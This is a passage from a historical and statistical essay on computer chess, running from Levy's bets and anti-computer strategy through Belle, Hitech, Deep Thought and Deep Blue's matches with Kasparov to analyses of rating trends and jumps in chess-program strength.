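Levy estimated his strength at the time at about 2360 to 2370 on the FIDE scale, or roughly 2510 on the USCF scale. This 150-point gap between the scales is larger than Hsu's later estimate of 70 to 100. Against a player rated 2510, a program rated 2030 should score about 0.3 points in five games. Chess 4.7 scored 1.5, which corresponds to a performance rating of about 2360. Without the fourth game, in which Levy chose to gamble, it would have scored half a point from four games, and its performance rating would have been about 2170, or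 190 points lower.

Levy thought the program was at least 200 points weaker than he was, and accepted Newborn's suggested rating of about 2000, perhaps more. That estimate agrees with the rating from the program's 31 tournament games, which is the better measure of its strength.

Douglas reported in December 1978 that Levy was offering $5,000 for a program that beat him in a match within five years. The *Omni* prize therefore probably dates from 1978, earlier than Levy remembered.

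### How Levy played against machines

Levy had worked on this way of playing for years. As director of the ACM tournaments from 1971, he saw the leading programs every year, and in 1975 he played a simultaneous exhibition against the entrants. Creative Computing (1977) reported that he took the computers "out of book", away from their stored openings, as soon as he could, and aimed for closed positions. Locked pawns leave few captures or direct threats in such positions.

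Levy explained his method to Newborn. Before each move he checked that the program had no trick within three, five or perhaps seven moves that would win material. If it had none, he was free to follow a much longer plan. He made moves that seemed pointless and would become useful only if the game developed as he expected. Meanwhile the program, with nothing to gain within its search depth, made aimless moves. Sooner or later it weakened a pawn or moved a piece away from where Levy planned to attack. He and Danny Kopec, another international master, later developed this into what Levy called the "do-nothing" strategy.

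The method exploited the depth limit of every program of the time. Beyond that limit, programs relied entirely on their evaluation functions, which could not recognize a plan. Mistakes in an open position usually lose material soon enough for the search to detect it, but in a closed position the loss may come twenty moves later. In one of the Toronto games, Levy aimed from the opening for a particular kind of endgame he knew from long experience with the Sicilian Defense, and he said he "pushed the program off the board".

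Levy thought he had played too quietly in the first game at Toronto and left himself in serious trouble. In February 1979 he played a sharp game again, against Chess 4.8 for German television, and drew after 89 moves. Including the Toronto match, he scored 3½ points from the four games he tried to keep quiet and half a point from the two he opened up. Six games are few, but the difference is in the direction he predicted.

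The Spectator (1989) warned that a player who tried to copy Levy, and was stronger than him but less experienced with computers, might be tempted into tactics before the machine had made a mistake and then get lost in the complications.

### Belle and Cray Blitz

On a general-purpose computer, updating the board, listing the legal moves and scoring positions takes a long series of instructions. Thompson and Condon built circuits for these jobs in their machine Belle. Its move generator had a small circuit for each of the 64 squares, so it could look for moves on all of them at once, while other circuits tracked and evaluated the position. An ordinary small computer controlled the machine overall.

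Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second, more than a hundred times as many as Chess 4.5 did on its supercomputer. Each extra ply takes 5.9 times the work, so a hundredfold gain in speed adds a little over two and a half plies to the search.

In 1980, at the third world computer championship in Linz, Belle tied for first with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, and won the play-off convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of chess knowledge. The result is weak evidence for such a general claim, because different people wrote the two programs for different machines. Thompson's experiments, in which Belle played itself at different depths, are a better test.

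Belle's early results against people were mixed. In 1980 it beat Jack Gibson, an expert rated 2050, 1½–½. The next year it lost both games to Carl Storey, a Canadian master rated 2204, and in 1982 it lost an exhibition game to the grandmaster J. H. Donner. That August, four of the best programs played four local experts at Carnegie Mellon. The experts, whose ratings averaged 2035, won 10–6. Belle scored 1½ points in its four games, a performance rating of about 1950.

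A year later, Belle scored 8½ out of 12 at the 1983 US Open, for a performance rating of 2363, over 400 points higher than in Pittsburgh. It earned its master title and its Fredkin award that year. The standard error from chance is about 170 points over four games and 100 over twelve, or about 200 for the difference between them, so luck could account for much of the gap but probably not all. Belle may have improved in between. Its opponents at the US Open also had less reason to prepare for it, since each met Belle in only one of twelve rounds, while the experts in Pittsburgh were playing a match against computers.

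Belle may not have been the first program to earn a master rating. Cray Blitz, which Robert Hyatt wrote for the Cray-1 supercomputer, won all five games in the 1981 Mississippi championship, including one against a master rated 2262. It finished with a rating of 2258, two years before Belle's title, but five games are a weak basis for a rating.

The main results against people are these, with ratings on the USCF scale:

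| Date | Program and hardware | Event | Program's score | Rating or performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–68 | Mac Hack, PDP-6 | Human tournaments | Not known in full | 1400, then 1529 |
| July 1976 | Chess 4.5, Cyber 175 | Paul Masson, Class B | 5 out of 5 | No finite performance |
| February 1977 | Chess 4.5 | Minnesota Open | 5 wins, perhaps 1 loss | About expert level |
| April 1978 | Chess 4.6 | Twin Cities Open | 5 out of 5 | 2040 |
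| August–September 1978 | Chess 4.7, Cyber 176 | Match with Levy | 1½ out of 5 | 2030 before the match |
| 1981 | Cray Blitz, Cray-1 | Mississippi championship | 5 out of 5 | 2258 |
| August 1982 | Belle, special circuits | Four experts, Carnegie Mellon | 1½ out of 4 | Performance about 1950 |
| 1983 | Belle, special circuits | US Open | 8½ out of 12 | Performance 2363 |
| April 1984 | Cray Blitz | Match with Levy | 0 out of 4 | — |

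### Levy against Cray Blitz, 1984

Cray Blitz won the world computer championship in New York in 1983, which made it the natural opponent when Levy's second bet came due. Levy had given up competitive chess against people in 1978, so Kopec helped him prepare, partly with a long series of fast games to sharpen his tactics again. Levy won the match 4–0 in London in April 1984. In 2005 he thought one of the four wins might have been a forfeit after a hardware failure.

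The ratings alone nearly explain the score, so it is weak evidence that the do-nothing strategy worked. If Cray Blitz really was at 2258 and Levy was between 2390 and 2520 on the same scale, the formula makes him the favorite in every game and, ignoring draws, gives him between a one in five and a nearly one in two chance of winning four in a row. The ratings don't explain how easy he found it. He said that he was never in trouble and that the program "never stood a chance".

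Levy's preparation also affects how a program's rating should be interpreted. A player who met Chess 4.5 in Minnesota played a single game against a kind of opponent he had probably never faced. Levy had watched such programs for a decade and knew that their weaknesses would recur from game to game unless the programmers fixed them. A rating from open tournaments therefore probably overstates how a program would have done against people who had studied it, and a match with Levy understates how it would have done against other players of his strength. The size of both errors is unknown. Few people had a reason to find out, since training as Levy and Kopec did would have been a lot of work for one round of a weekend tournament.

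## Chess machines from Hitech to Deep Blue, 1985 to 1997

In 1985, a year after Levy beat Cray Blitz, two projects at Carnegie Mellon University were trying to improve on Belle. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, led the group that built Hitech. The other project began with one graduate student, Feng-hsiung Hsu, whose machines ChipTest and Deep Thought led to IBM's Deep Blue.

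### Hitech

Berliner built Hitech with Carl Ebeling, Murray Campbell and Gordon Goetsch. Like Belle, it had a circuit for every square. The group could not fit all the circuits on one chip, so it gave each square its own chip. Hsu said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that Hitech actually used 80 chips, including those for castling and similar moves, and was about as fast as Belle.

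Hitech did not search much deeper than Belle, but it had more chess knowledge. Its evaluation circuits recognized patterns of pieces and pawns. Berliner's group thought Cray Blitz had achieved so little against human players because it lacked such knowledge.

Berliner (1988), in *Hitech Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, reported that Hitech won the Pennsylvania State Championship in July 1988 with 4½ points out of 5. The field of 46 included eight masters. In the last round Hitech beat Ed Formanek, an international master who needed only a draw to win the championship. A senior master has a USCF rating of at least 2400.

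That September Hitech became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a match, winning 3½–½ over four games against Arnold Denker, a former US champion. Their USCF ratings were almost the same, 2407 for Hitech and 2410 for Denker, and between equal players a score that lopsided comes up about once in 15 matches. Denker was 74 and long past his best, so beating him was weaker evidence of grandmaster strength than his title suggests.

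### A move generator on one chip

In 1985 Berliner's group asked Hsu to help design more evaluation hardware for Hitech. Hsu decided that the 64-chip layout was the problem, because signals passed much more slowly between chips than within one. He wrote to Berliner that a single chip could do the work. Berliner, who had earlier heard a different opinion from Hsu, was angry, and the collaboration ended. Hsu's adviser, H. T. Kung, let him build the chip himself provided he was quick. Hsu gave himself six months, the time he believed Thompson and Condon had spent on Belle.

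His chip used Belle's method, which Hsu describes in two steps. First, each piece of the side to move sends signals along its lines of attack, and the circuit selects the most valuable enemy piece they reach. Then that piece's square sends signals back along the same lines, and the circuit selects the least valuable piece that can capture there. The first move generated is therefore a pawn taking a queen, if one is available. Such captures are often good, so the circuit also supplies the move ordering that alpha-beta needs.

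A chess machine has to track which moves it has already tried in a position. Belle kept a record in memory, which would have taken thousands of transistors on Hsu's chip. Hsu instead had the chip recompute the record each time from the last move searched, which took about 20 transistors per square. This would have been wasteful in software, but it took almost no time in hardware. The finished chip could in theory handle two million positions a second.

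Thomas Anantharaman wrote a program for the chip, and the team entered ChipTest in the 1986 ACM tournament after seven weeks of preparation. ChipTest examined about 50,000 positions a second, far below the chip's limit, and scored 50 percent. A year later, with the hardware properly programmed, it examined 300,000 to 400,000 positions a second and won all its games.

ChipTest had also gained a new search method, singular extensions, between the two tournaments. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that the idea came from watching other programs in 1986 enter forced lines without detecting that they were losing. When a player has only one reply that avoids disaster, the real trouble may lie just past the program's depth limit. With singular extensions, a program that finds one move much better than all the alternatives searches that move more deeply than usual. It has to spend time checking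 that the alternatives are worse, but the extra depth goes to the lines where the horizon effect does the most damage.

ChipTest's improvement in 1987 cannot be credited to speed alone, because the team also changed the search. The next machine combined the same ideas with more hardware.

### Deep Thought

After the 1987 win, Kung found $5,000 for a successor. Hsu named it Deep Thought, after the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It used two of his chips and examined about 700,000 positions a second. Campbell, who was also on the team, told *Scientific American* that it was a side project and that his own work at Carnegie Mellon was on artificial intelligence more generally.

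At its first tournament against people, in Pittsburgh in May 1988, Deep Thought tied for second in a field of more than 20 masters, ahead of Hitech and ChipTest. At the US Open in August it scored 8½ out of 12, the same as Belle five years earlier, although Berliner notes that hardware and software bugs spoiled some of its play. It also beat Igor Ivanov, an international master whom Berliner considered as strong as the average grandmaster. Ivanov, who had beaten Hitech easily, began the game reading a magazine, but he had put it down by move 19 and resigned on move 29.

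Deep Thought's best result came in November at the Software Toolworks Championship in California, where it scored 6½ out of 8 and tied for first with the grandmaster Tony Miles. Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, also played. In the third round Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, who had a FIDE rating of 2560. Hsu wrote in the AIList Digest that Larsen was the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament.

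Hsu gave Deep Thought's performance in that event as 2745 on the USCF scale, though the standard error over eight games is about 120 points. In its first 42 rated games it had scored six points out of seven against international masters but only one out of three against grandmasters, and a bug had cost it a draw in one of those losses. Its official USCF rating was later 2551, or about 2460 on the FIDE scale by Hsu's estimate of the gap between the two. (In 2005 Hsu recalled 2551 as its performance in the May tournament, but he may have been thinking of the official rating.) Deep Thought could beat grandmasters, but its rating was at the lower end of their range.

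Kasparov played two games against Deep Thought in New York in October 1989 and won both. He was rated almost 300 points higher on the USCF scale, which, ignoring draws, implies about a 70 percent chance of winning both games. The builders therefore learned little from the result that they could not have predicted from the ratings.

Levy's 4–0 loss in London that December is more surprising. Deep Thought was rated about 290 points higher than Cray Blitz had been when Levy beat it 4–0 in 1984. If Levy was still as strong as in 1984, Deep Thought was the favorite by only 30 to 160 points and, again assuming no draws, its chance of winning all four games was between one in eleven and one in four. But Levy had long been out of competitive practice, and his quiet style no longer protected him from a machine that searched several plies deeper.

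### PC programs at fast time limits

IBM hired Hsu, Campbell and Anantharaman and took over the project in 1989. While they worked on a new machine, Kasparov lost games, all at fast time limits, to programs that ran on personal computers. At a blitz tournament in Munich in May 1994, with five minutes for each player, Fritz 3 beat him and tied with him for first place. Kasparov won the play-off without losing a game. In August, Chess Genius beat him 1½–½ with 25 minutes for each player, knocking him out of a tournament in London.

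These results didn't mean that a PC was as strong as the world champion at normal speed. Hsu points out that a computer first beat a grandmaster at blitz in 1977, but none did so in a regulation game until 11 years later. He also cites Viswanathan Anand's 1998 games against a PC program. Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 1½–4½ at blitz and other shortened time limits but won 1½–½ at regulation speed. (The article misprints the year as 1988.) Two games at the slower speed are too few to prove much alone, but they fit the pattern Chess 4.7 had shown twenty years before, of computers doing better against people in faster games.

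Nor did these wins count toward the Fredkin Prize, because players in a regulation match have about three minutes per move on average.

### How Deep Blue worked

Work on a new chip began in earnest in 1992, and the first version was ready in 1995, according to Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. Until then the team used Deep Thought II, built from 21 of the old chips, which gradually began to fail. Joe Hoane replaced Anantharaman as programmer. IBM entered a prototype under the name Deep Blue in the 1995 world computer championship in Hong Kong. It drew with WChess and lost to Fritz, both PC programs.

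Unlike the old chip, which only generated moves, the new one also evaluated positions and ran the last part of the search, so it was a complete chess machine. A general-purpose computer needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work for one position. The 1997 version contained about 1.5 million transistors and examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

These were the machines in order:

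| Machine | Builders | Chess chips | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitech, from 1985 | Berliner, Ebeling, Campbell, Goetsch | 80, including one per square | About 160,000 |
| ChipTest, 1986–87 | Hsu, Anantharaman, Campbell | 1 | 50,000, then 300,000–400,000 |
| Deep Thought, 1988–91 | Hsu, Anantharaman, Campbell, Browne, Nowatzyk | 2 | About 700,000 |
| Deep Thought II, 1992–95 | Hsu, Campbell, Hoane | 21 | A few million |
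| Deep Blue, 1996 | Hsu, Campbell, Hoane | 216 | About 100 million |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Hsu, Campbell, Hoane | 480 | About 200 million |

Hsu counts 30 processors with 16 chips each in the 1997 machine, while Schaeffer and Plaat reported 32 nodes and 512 chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies in software. All 30 then shared the resulting positions and searched another four plies, also in software. The chips searched the last four plies and did the quiescence search. The software covered two-thirds of the depth but less than 1 percent of the positions, so the team could make its search as elaborate as they liked without slowing the machine much. The software's search extensions followed forcing lines to about 40 plies.

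The chips could together have examined a billion positions a second if all had been constantly busy. In practice the machine sustained about 200 million, some 1,250 times Belle's speed. At Hsu's rate of four plies for every thousandfold increase in speed, that would add just over four plies to the roughly eight that Belle had searched. The machine's ordinary 12-ply search in 1997 was therefore about as deep as Belle's design would have reached with the same increase in speed.

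A chip evaluated a position in two stages. The fast stage took one clock cycle and added up the largest and simplest terms, such as the average value of each piece on its square. If that estimate was far too good or too bad to affect the choice of move, the chip stopped. Otherwise, the slow stage took 11 cycles to scan the board column by column for pins, weak pawns, trapped pieces, threats to the king and many other features. Only about 15 percent of positions needed the slow stage at normal search depths, so Hsu could add a great deal of knowledge without slowing the chip much.

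### The 1996 match

Deep Blue and Kasparov played six games in Philadelphia from 10 to 17 February 1996. Deep Blue won game one in 37 moves, becoming the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a game at normal tournament speed. Borchers's *Checkmate in 37 moves* reports that 3,000 spectators watched the game.

Kasparov won the second game, which Deep Blue played without its opening book because of a configuration error. The next two games were draws, leaving the match at 2–2. In the fifth game, Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves. Deep Blue's team declined, and the machine lost. It was the only game of the match that Black won. In the sixth game, Kasparov built up his position slowly, much as Levy used to, while Deep Blue made moves with no purpose. By the end, its pieces were stuck in a corner. Kasparov won the match 4–2.

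Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. Kasparov had found gaps in the machine's chess knowledge during the match and exploited them in the last two games, and the machine had no comparable way of learning about him. Hsu saw the same pattern in Levy's win over Cray Blitz.

### What changed before the rematch

Campbell told AI Business, in *25 Years Ago Today*, that the team had doubled the system's size and speed and had also put much more chess knowledge into the hardware. Hsu writes that the new design put chess knowledge ahead of speed. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team chose to spend the time on chess knowledge instead.

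Much of that knowledge came from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that Benjamin played against the machine every day and took back moves until he found a way to beat it. Each such game exposed a weakness, including one in how the machine handled rooks. Beginners learn to put their rooks on an open file, a column without pawns, but the opponent can often respond by exchanging the rooks. Benjamin showed the team that it can be better to line the pieces up behind a pawn and open the file later, at the best moment. Hsu added a bonus for this to the chip.

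The team also compared the machine's choices with moves that grandmasters had made. The usual evaluation term for controlling an open file predicted those moves badly. An open file mattered only if the rook could later use it to enter the opponent's position, so the team split the term into finer ones. Hsu recalled about 3,000 terms in all, while other descriptions give 8,000. The number depends on what counts as a separate term.

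The team could change the weight of each term in software. Hsu thought this essential for a match, because they could correct a weakness overnight if Kasparov found one. In 1997 they changed weights between games.

Three other grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian, prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. For positions outside that book, the machine had an "extended book," a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games that steered it toward moves with good records but did not force it to play them.

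In early tests a single chip, running at about a tenth of its normal speed because of a bug, won all ten games against two leading PC programs. The chips went on to score 38 points out of 40 against such programs, which implies a lead of 300 to 500 rating points. Hsu dismissed that figure as a measure of real strength because the chips kept exploiting the same few weaknesses in the programs.

### The 1997 match

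The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov won the first game. Shortly before the match, the team had used an automatic tuning method and, based on its results, raised the weights for king safety so far that the scores hit their upper limit. The evaluation then gave a badly exposed king the same score as a hopelessly exposed one, and Deep Blue weakened the pawns in front of its own king. It played a legal move at random on move 44, reportedly because of another bug. According to some accounts, Kasparov took this for a sign of very deep calculation.

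In the second game, Deep Blue put its heavy pieces on a closed file, as Benjamin had advised, and Kasparov had to defend for hours. He resigned after 45 moves. By the next morning, his friends had found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, a series of checks the opponent cannot escape.

Kasparov began the third game by moving his queen's pawn one square, an unusual move meant to take the machine out of its opening book. That game and the next two were draws, so the match was tied at 2½ each before the last game.

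Kasparov lost the sixth game in 19 moves. He allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a pawn and an attack on his king. The sacrifice was known to be good for White, but PC programs of the time usually misplayed the position afterwards by taking back a pawn at the first opportunity and losing the attack. Hsu thought that Kasparov was gambling on this, and that the 1996 machine would also have gone wrong. The team had tested the position two months earlier. The new evaluation scored White a pawn ahead, although White was two pawns down in material, because it valued the danger to Black's king at three pawns.

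| Game | White in 1996 | Result (moves) | White in 1997 | Result (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won (37) | Kasparov | Kasparov won (45) |
| 2 | Kasparov | Kasparov won (73) | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won (45) |
| 3 | Deep Blue | Draw (39) | Kasparov | Draw (48) |
| 4 | Kasparov | Draw (50) | Deep Blue | Draw (56) |
| 5 | Deep Blue | Kasparov won (47) | Kasparov | Draw (49) |
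| 6 | Kasparov | Kasparov won (43) | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won (19) |
| Match | | Kasparov, 4–2 | | Deep Blue, 3½–2½ |

### Kasparov's complaints

Kasparov's most serious charge concerned the second game, in which he suspected that a grandmaster had stepped in. On moves 36 and 37, Deep Blue could have won pawns with its queen, but it exchanged a pair of pawns and moved a bishop to the center instead, which left Kasparov without counterplay. The PC programs he had studied nearly always took material when they could. IBM denied the charge and said that people had intervened only between games, as the rules allowed. Goodrich (2021) also rejects the accusation of cheating in *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat Chess Champion Kasparov*.

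Hsu's explanation is at least plausible, since the team had spent a year giving the machine the kind of knowledge that PC programs lacked. The end of the game also slightly supports IBM, because a grandmaster secretly checking the moves might have noticed the perpetual check that Deep Blue allowed, although Kasparov himself missed it.

He also asked for printouts of the machine's logs, which recorded its calculations. IBM refused at the time and later published them on the internet. IBM could have settled much of the argument by giving the logs to a neutral person on the day, since logs that the accused party releases long afterwards are less convincing. Its refusal increased suspicion but was not evidence of cheating.

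Kasparov wanted to study Deep Blue's other games before the match. IBM also refused this, so he prepared by studying PC programs. According to Hsu, the full 1997 machine played only six games, all against Kasparov, so there were no earlier games by that exact machine. But the team had practice games from smaller versions and kept them private, while Kasparov's own games were public and IBM was paying grandmasters to prepare against him. The machine's side therefore had the advantage in preparation that Levy had held against Cray Blitz. The match tested both sides' preparation as well as their strength at the board, though this doesn't make the result invalid.

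Kasparov and IBM had each won one match when Kasparov demanded a third. IBM declined and dismantled the machine. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that the matter was "a done deal" and that the press would have had less interest in another match.

### What six games can show

Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6 in 1997, or 0.583 per game. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating difference that would produce this as an expected score:

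D = 400 × log₁₀(0.583 / 0.417) ≈ 58 points.

Hsu put Kasparov's rating at about 2815, which makes Deep Blue's performance rating about 2875. He added that nobody should take the figure too seriously after so few games.

Deep Blue's six scores against Kasparov were 0, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.376, and dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.15 for the average. The 95 percent range extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.28 to 0.88 points per game, so Deep Blue could have been anywhere from 160 rating points weaker than Kasparov to 350 points stronger. With only six games, even this range is rough, and a stricter method would widen it.

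A machine could have won the six-game match without being stronger than Kasparov. If half the games end in draws, a machine exactly equal to him wins such a match 39 percent of the time, and one that is 100 rating points weaker wins about 9 percent of the time. The two sides would have had to play about 80 games to distinguish a true lead of 58 points from no lead.

The match was also close. If Kasparov had found the perpetual check in the second game, and the other games had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3 and the Fredkin Prize would have stayed unclaimed. The prize required the machine to win only one match, without evidence that it would win the next.

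Even the improvement from 1996 to 1997 is uncertain from the match scores alone. Deep Blue's score rose from 2 points to 3½, equivalent to a gain of nearly 180 rating points, but that gain is only slightly larger than its standard error. Over both matches Kasparov scored 6½ and Deep Blue 5½. There is no real doubt that the second machine was better, because its builders had doubled its speed and corrected known faults.

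The best other evidence of Deep Blue's strength comes from Deep Blue Jr., a small version that ran on one workstation. It played the grandmasters who worked on the project, whose FIDE ratings averaged in the high 2500s, and Hsu reports that it scored better than three to one. By the rating formula, that score puts it above 2700, among the ten best players in the world. These were private games between colleagues, with no prize at stake, and Hsu doesn't give the number of games or the time limit. But the grandmasters knew the machine's weaknesses better than Kasparov could have, and the full Deep Blue had about 30 times as much hardware. Deep Blue was therefore plausibly close to Kasparov's level in May 1997, whichever of the two was stronger.

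## Ratings plotted over time

Mac Hack had a rating of 1400 in 1967, and thirty years later Deep Blue performed at about 2875 against Kasparov, an average gain of 49 points a year. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different scales and the second reflects only six games. But researchers who plotted many more ratings found similar rates, from about 38 to 50 points a year.

### The series and their sources

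Grace (2013) collected the chess ratings then available for *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a study of how fast algorithms improve. She concluded that chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades, and that progress had been smooth since the 1960s except in the last five years. Her figure summarizes several lists rather than the slope of a single fitted line. One of them, a chart that L. Stephen Coles drew in 1994, showed a gain of about 40 points a year since 1960.

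Luke Muehlhauser compiled another of Prost's series in 2011. He took most of the ratings up to Deep Blue from a graph in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot*, three early ones from a Computer Museum report, and those from Fritz 6.0 onward from the SSDF list. Prost describes the series as running from 1963 to 2011, but Muehlhauser wrote that he had left out entries from before 1965 and after 2008. Prost calls its slope "strikingly linear", from about 1500 for Mac Hack to about 3200 for Deep Rybka 3. A rise of 1,700 points from 1965 to 2008 is about 40 points a year. The pool of opponents also changes partway through the series. Up to 1997 it follows mainframe programs and chess machines, which mostly earned their ratings against people, and after that it follows PC programs that earned theirs against one another.

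The SSDF list rates programs within one pool. It covered 42,401 games by April 1995 and 162,991 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, far more than any program played against people. Each side has two hours for its first 40 moves, about the pace of a serious human tournament. Grace found that the year-end leader's rating rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, by 50 points a year.

Several later sources reuse this list, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Muehlhauser and Grace both took the year-end leaders from Wikipedia. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* covers 1985 to 2023, but its figures up to 2019 were copied by hand from a Chess.com video that drew on the SSDF.

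*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) has the longest series, running from Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The fitted line rises by 37.6 points a year. The data up to 2006 come from games between programs and people, and the later data come from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play only one another.

A newer list, CCRL, began in 2006 and also rates programs by their games against each other. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* shows the rating of CCRL's best single-processor program rising from 2921 in 2006 to 3506 in 2021, an average of 39 points a year.

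| Series | Years | Pool | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coles | 1960–1994 | Not known | About 40 |
| Muehlhauser | 1965–2008 | Mostly human pools, then SSDF | About 40 |
| SSDF year-end leaders | 1985–2007 | SSDF | 50 |
| Grace, overall estimate | Four decades to 2013 | Several combined | About 50 |
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | Games against people to 2006, then the computer championship | 37.6 |
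| rebel13.nl | 2006–2021 | CCRL, one processor | 39 |

The difference between 37.6 and 50 points a year adds up to about 500 points over forty years, the gap between a master and one of the best players in the world. The series show steady progress but give only a rough estimate of its pace.

### Working out a slope

Corbit, in *What was the top Chess engine before it was Stockfish*, gives the SSDF's year-end leaders. These are some of them:

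| Year | Rating | Leader | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502, 4 MHz |
| 1985 | 1827 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 68000, 12 MHz |
| 1987 | 1923 | Mephisto Dallas | 68020, 14 MHz |
| 1988 | 1993 | Mephisto MM 4 Turbo Kit | 6502, 16 MHz |
| 1990 | 2138 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz |
| 1993 | 2235 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 486, 50–66 MHz |
| 1996 | 2337 | Rebel 8.0 | Pentium, 90 MHz |
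| 1997 | 2418 | HIARCS 6.0 | Pentium MMX, 200 MHz |
| 1998 | 2460 | Fritz 5.0 | Pentium MMX, 200 MHz |

From the end of 1984 to the end of 1997, the slope is

(2418 − 1631) / 13 = 60.5 points a year.

If the series starts in 1985 instead, it is

(2418 − 1827) / 12 = 49.3 points a year.

Moving the starting point by one year cuts the slope by almost a fifth, because the leader's rating rose by 196 points in 1985, more than in any later year up to 1998. HIARCS was 433 points below Kasparov's later peak of 2851. At the steeper slope, the top rating on the list would have reached that level early in 2005, and at the shallower one, in the autumn of 2006.

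A least-squares line through all the year-end figures depends less on the first and last values. It rises 53 points a year from 1984 to 1997, or 49 if it starts in 1985. Sampling error adds some uncertainty, since the leading programs' ratings in 1995 had margins of about 50 points either way. Errors of that size at both ends would typically change a 12-year slope by about 6 points a year.

According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the Swedish association also lowered its rating scale several times in the 1980s and by another 100 points in 2000, because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with people's. The April 1995 list had Chess Genius 3.0 at 2439, but Corbit's table has a different program leading at the end of that year with only 2306, so the table probably uses the lowered scale throughout. A line from the 1995 figure of 2439 to Rybka 1.2's 2902 in June 2006 rises by 41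 points a year. Subtracting 100 points from the 1995 figure, to match the later scale, raises the slope to 50.

The association replaced its "standard hardware" every few years. In ChessBase's July 2002 report *Fritz tops the computer lists again*, the list's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, describes the move from a 200 MHz processor to a 450 MHz one in September 1999. The slope of the SSDF ratings therefore reflects both better programs and faster computers, and the ratings alone cannot show how much each contributed.

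### Testing for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has tested the SSDF series for sudden jumps. Grace was the primary author of some of its chess work. The group wanted to know how often technologies jump ahead of their past trend, since an AI system that did so might catch people unprepared.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures discontinuities in years of progress at the past rate. For each new data point, the method divides the new gain by the average past rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In the paper's example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800. It has made 100 years' progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. A discontinuity counts as substantial at ten years and large at a hundred. A catch-up to the old trend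 after a long standstill doesn't count.

To apply the method, a researcher has to judge whether the past trend is a straight line or an exponential, and when a new trend has begun. The test requires at least two earlier data points, so it cannot be applied to the 196-point rise in 1985, when the series had only one earlier figure.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the growth in SSDF ratings as linear and finds no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest discontinuity was four years, in 2008. That September, Deep Rybka 3 led the list at 3238, about 315 points above the previous leader, Rybka 2.3.1, as rated in SSDF (2020). The list had been rising by about 56 points a year since 1984, so about one year brought a gain that would have taken between five and six years at that rate.

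The 315-point jump has two likely causes, which occurred at the same time. The association had just moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz Athlon computer to one with four processor cores running at 2.4 GHz, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. Deep Rybka 3 was also a much better program. Grace notes that CCRL and another list, CEGT, recorded large jumps at about the same time without changing their hardware. In rebel13.nl's single-processor figures, Rybka 3 was rated 87 points above the previous year's best program, the largest annual gain from 2006 to 2021. Neither cause alone would have produced 315 points, and the jump might not have stood out if they had occurred at different times.

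Ten years is a demanding threshold for this series. With ratings rising by 50 points a year, a program would have to gain 550 points within a year to make a ten-year discontinuity. That gain would take it from master level to around the top ten in the world, and it would score about 96 percent against its predecessor. A gain of 300 points in a year would surprise chess players but still fall well short of the threshold. The result rules out a ten-year jump in PC chess from one year to the next, but not smaller jumps that would matter a great deal to people playing against the programs.

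AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated in 2020, reports ten events that produced clear jumps of more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 smaller or less clear jumps. The group chose its cases partly because someone had suggested they might contain jumps, so jumps should be more common among them than among technologies in general. The chess ratings were smooth by comparison with these cases.

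### The machines missing from the list

The SSDF tested programs people could buy, on the kinds of computers they might own. Its list never included Belle, Hitech, Deep Thought or Deep Blue. A test of the SSDF series therefore cannot show whether the machines that won the Fredkin awards were jumps in playing strength.

Deep Thought and Deep Blue would each have been a large jump on the SSDF graph. Deep Thought's official rating was equivalent to about 2460 FIDE. The SSDF leader at the end of 1987 had 1923, so adding Deep Thought in 1988 would have shown a gain of 537 points in one year. At 50 points a year, that gain would have taken 9.7 years. Deep Blue's performance of 2875 in 1997 was 538 points above the SSDF leader of 1996, equivalent to 9.8 years of progress.

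Both fall just below the ten-year line, but the calculation is far too imprecise to tell which side they belong on. An error of 100 points in matching the SSDF scale to the human one would change either result by two years. The results also depend on the assumed rate of progress. If we use the 97 points a year that the SSDF leaders gained from 1984 to 1987, Deep Thought's jump shrinks to four and a half years.

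Deep Thought and Deep Blue were about equally far ahead of the PC programs. The SSDF leader reached 2460 in 1998, ten years after Deep Thought, and passed 2875 in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue. The ratings of purpose-built chess machines seem to have followed a separate line, roughly parallel to that of the PC programs and about a decade ahead. Each apparent jump comes from switching from PC programs to purpose-built machines.

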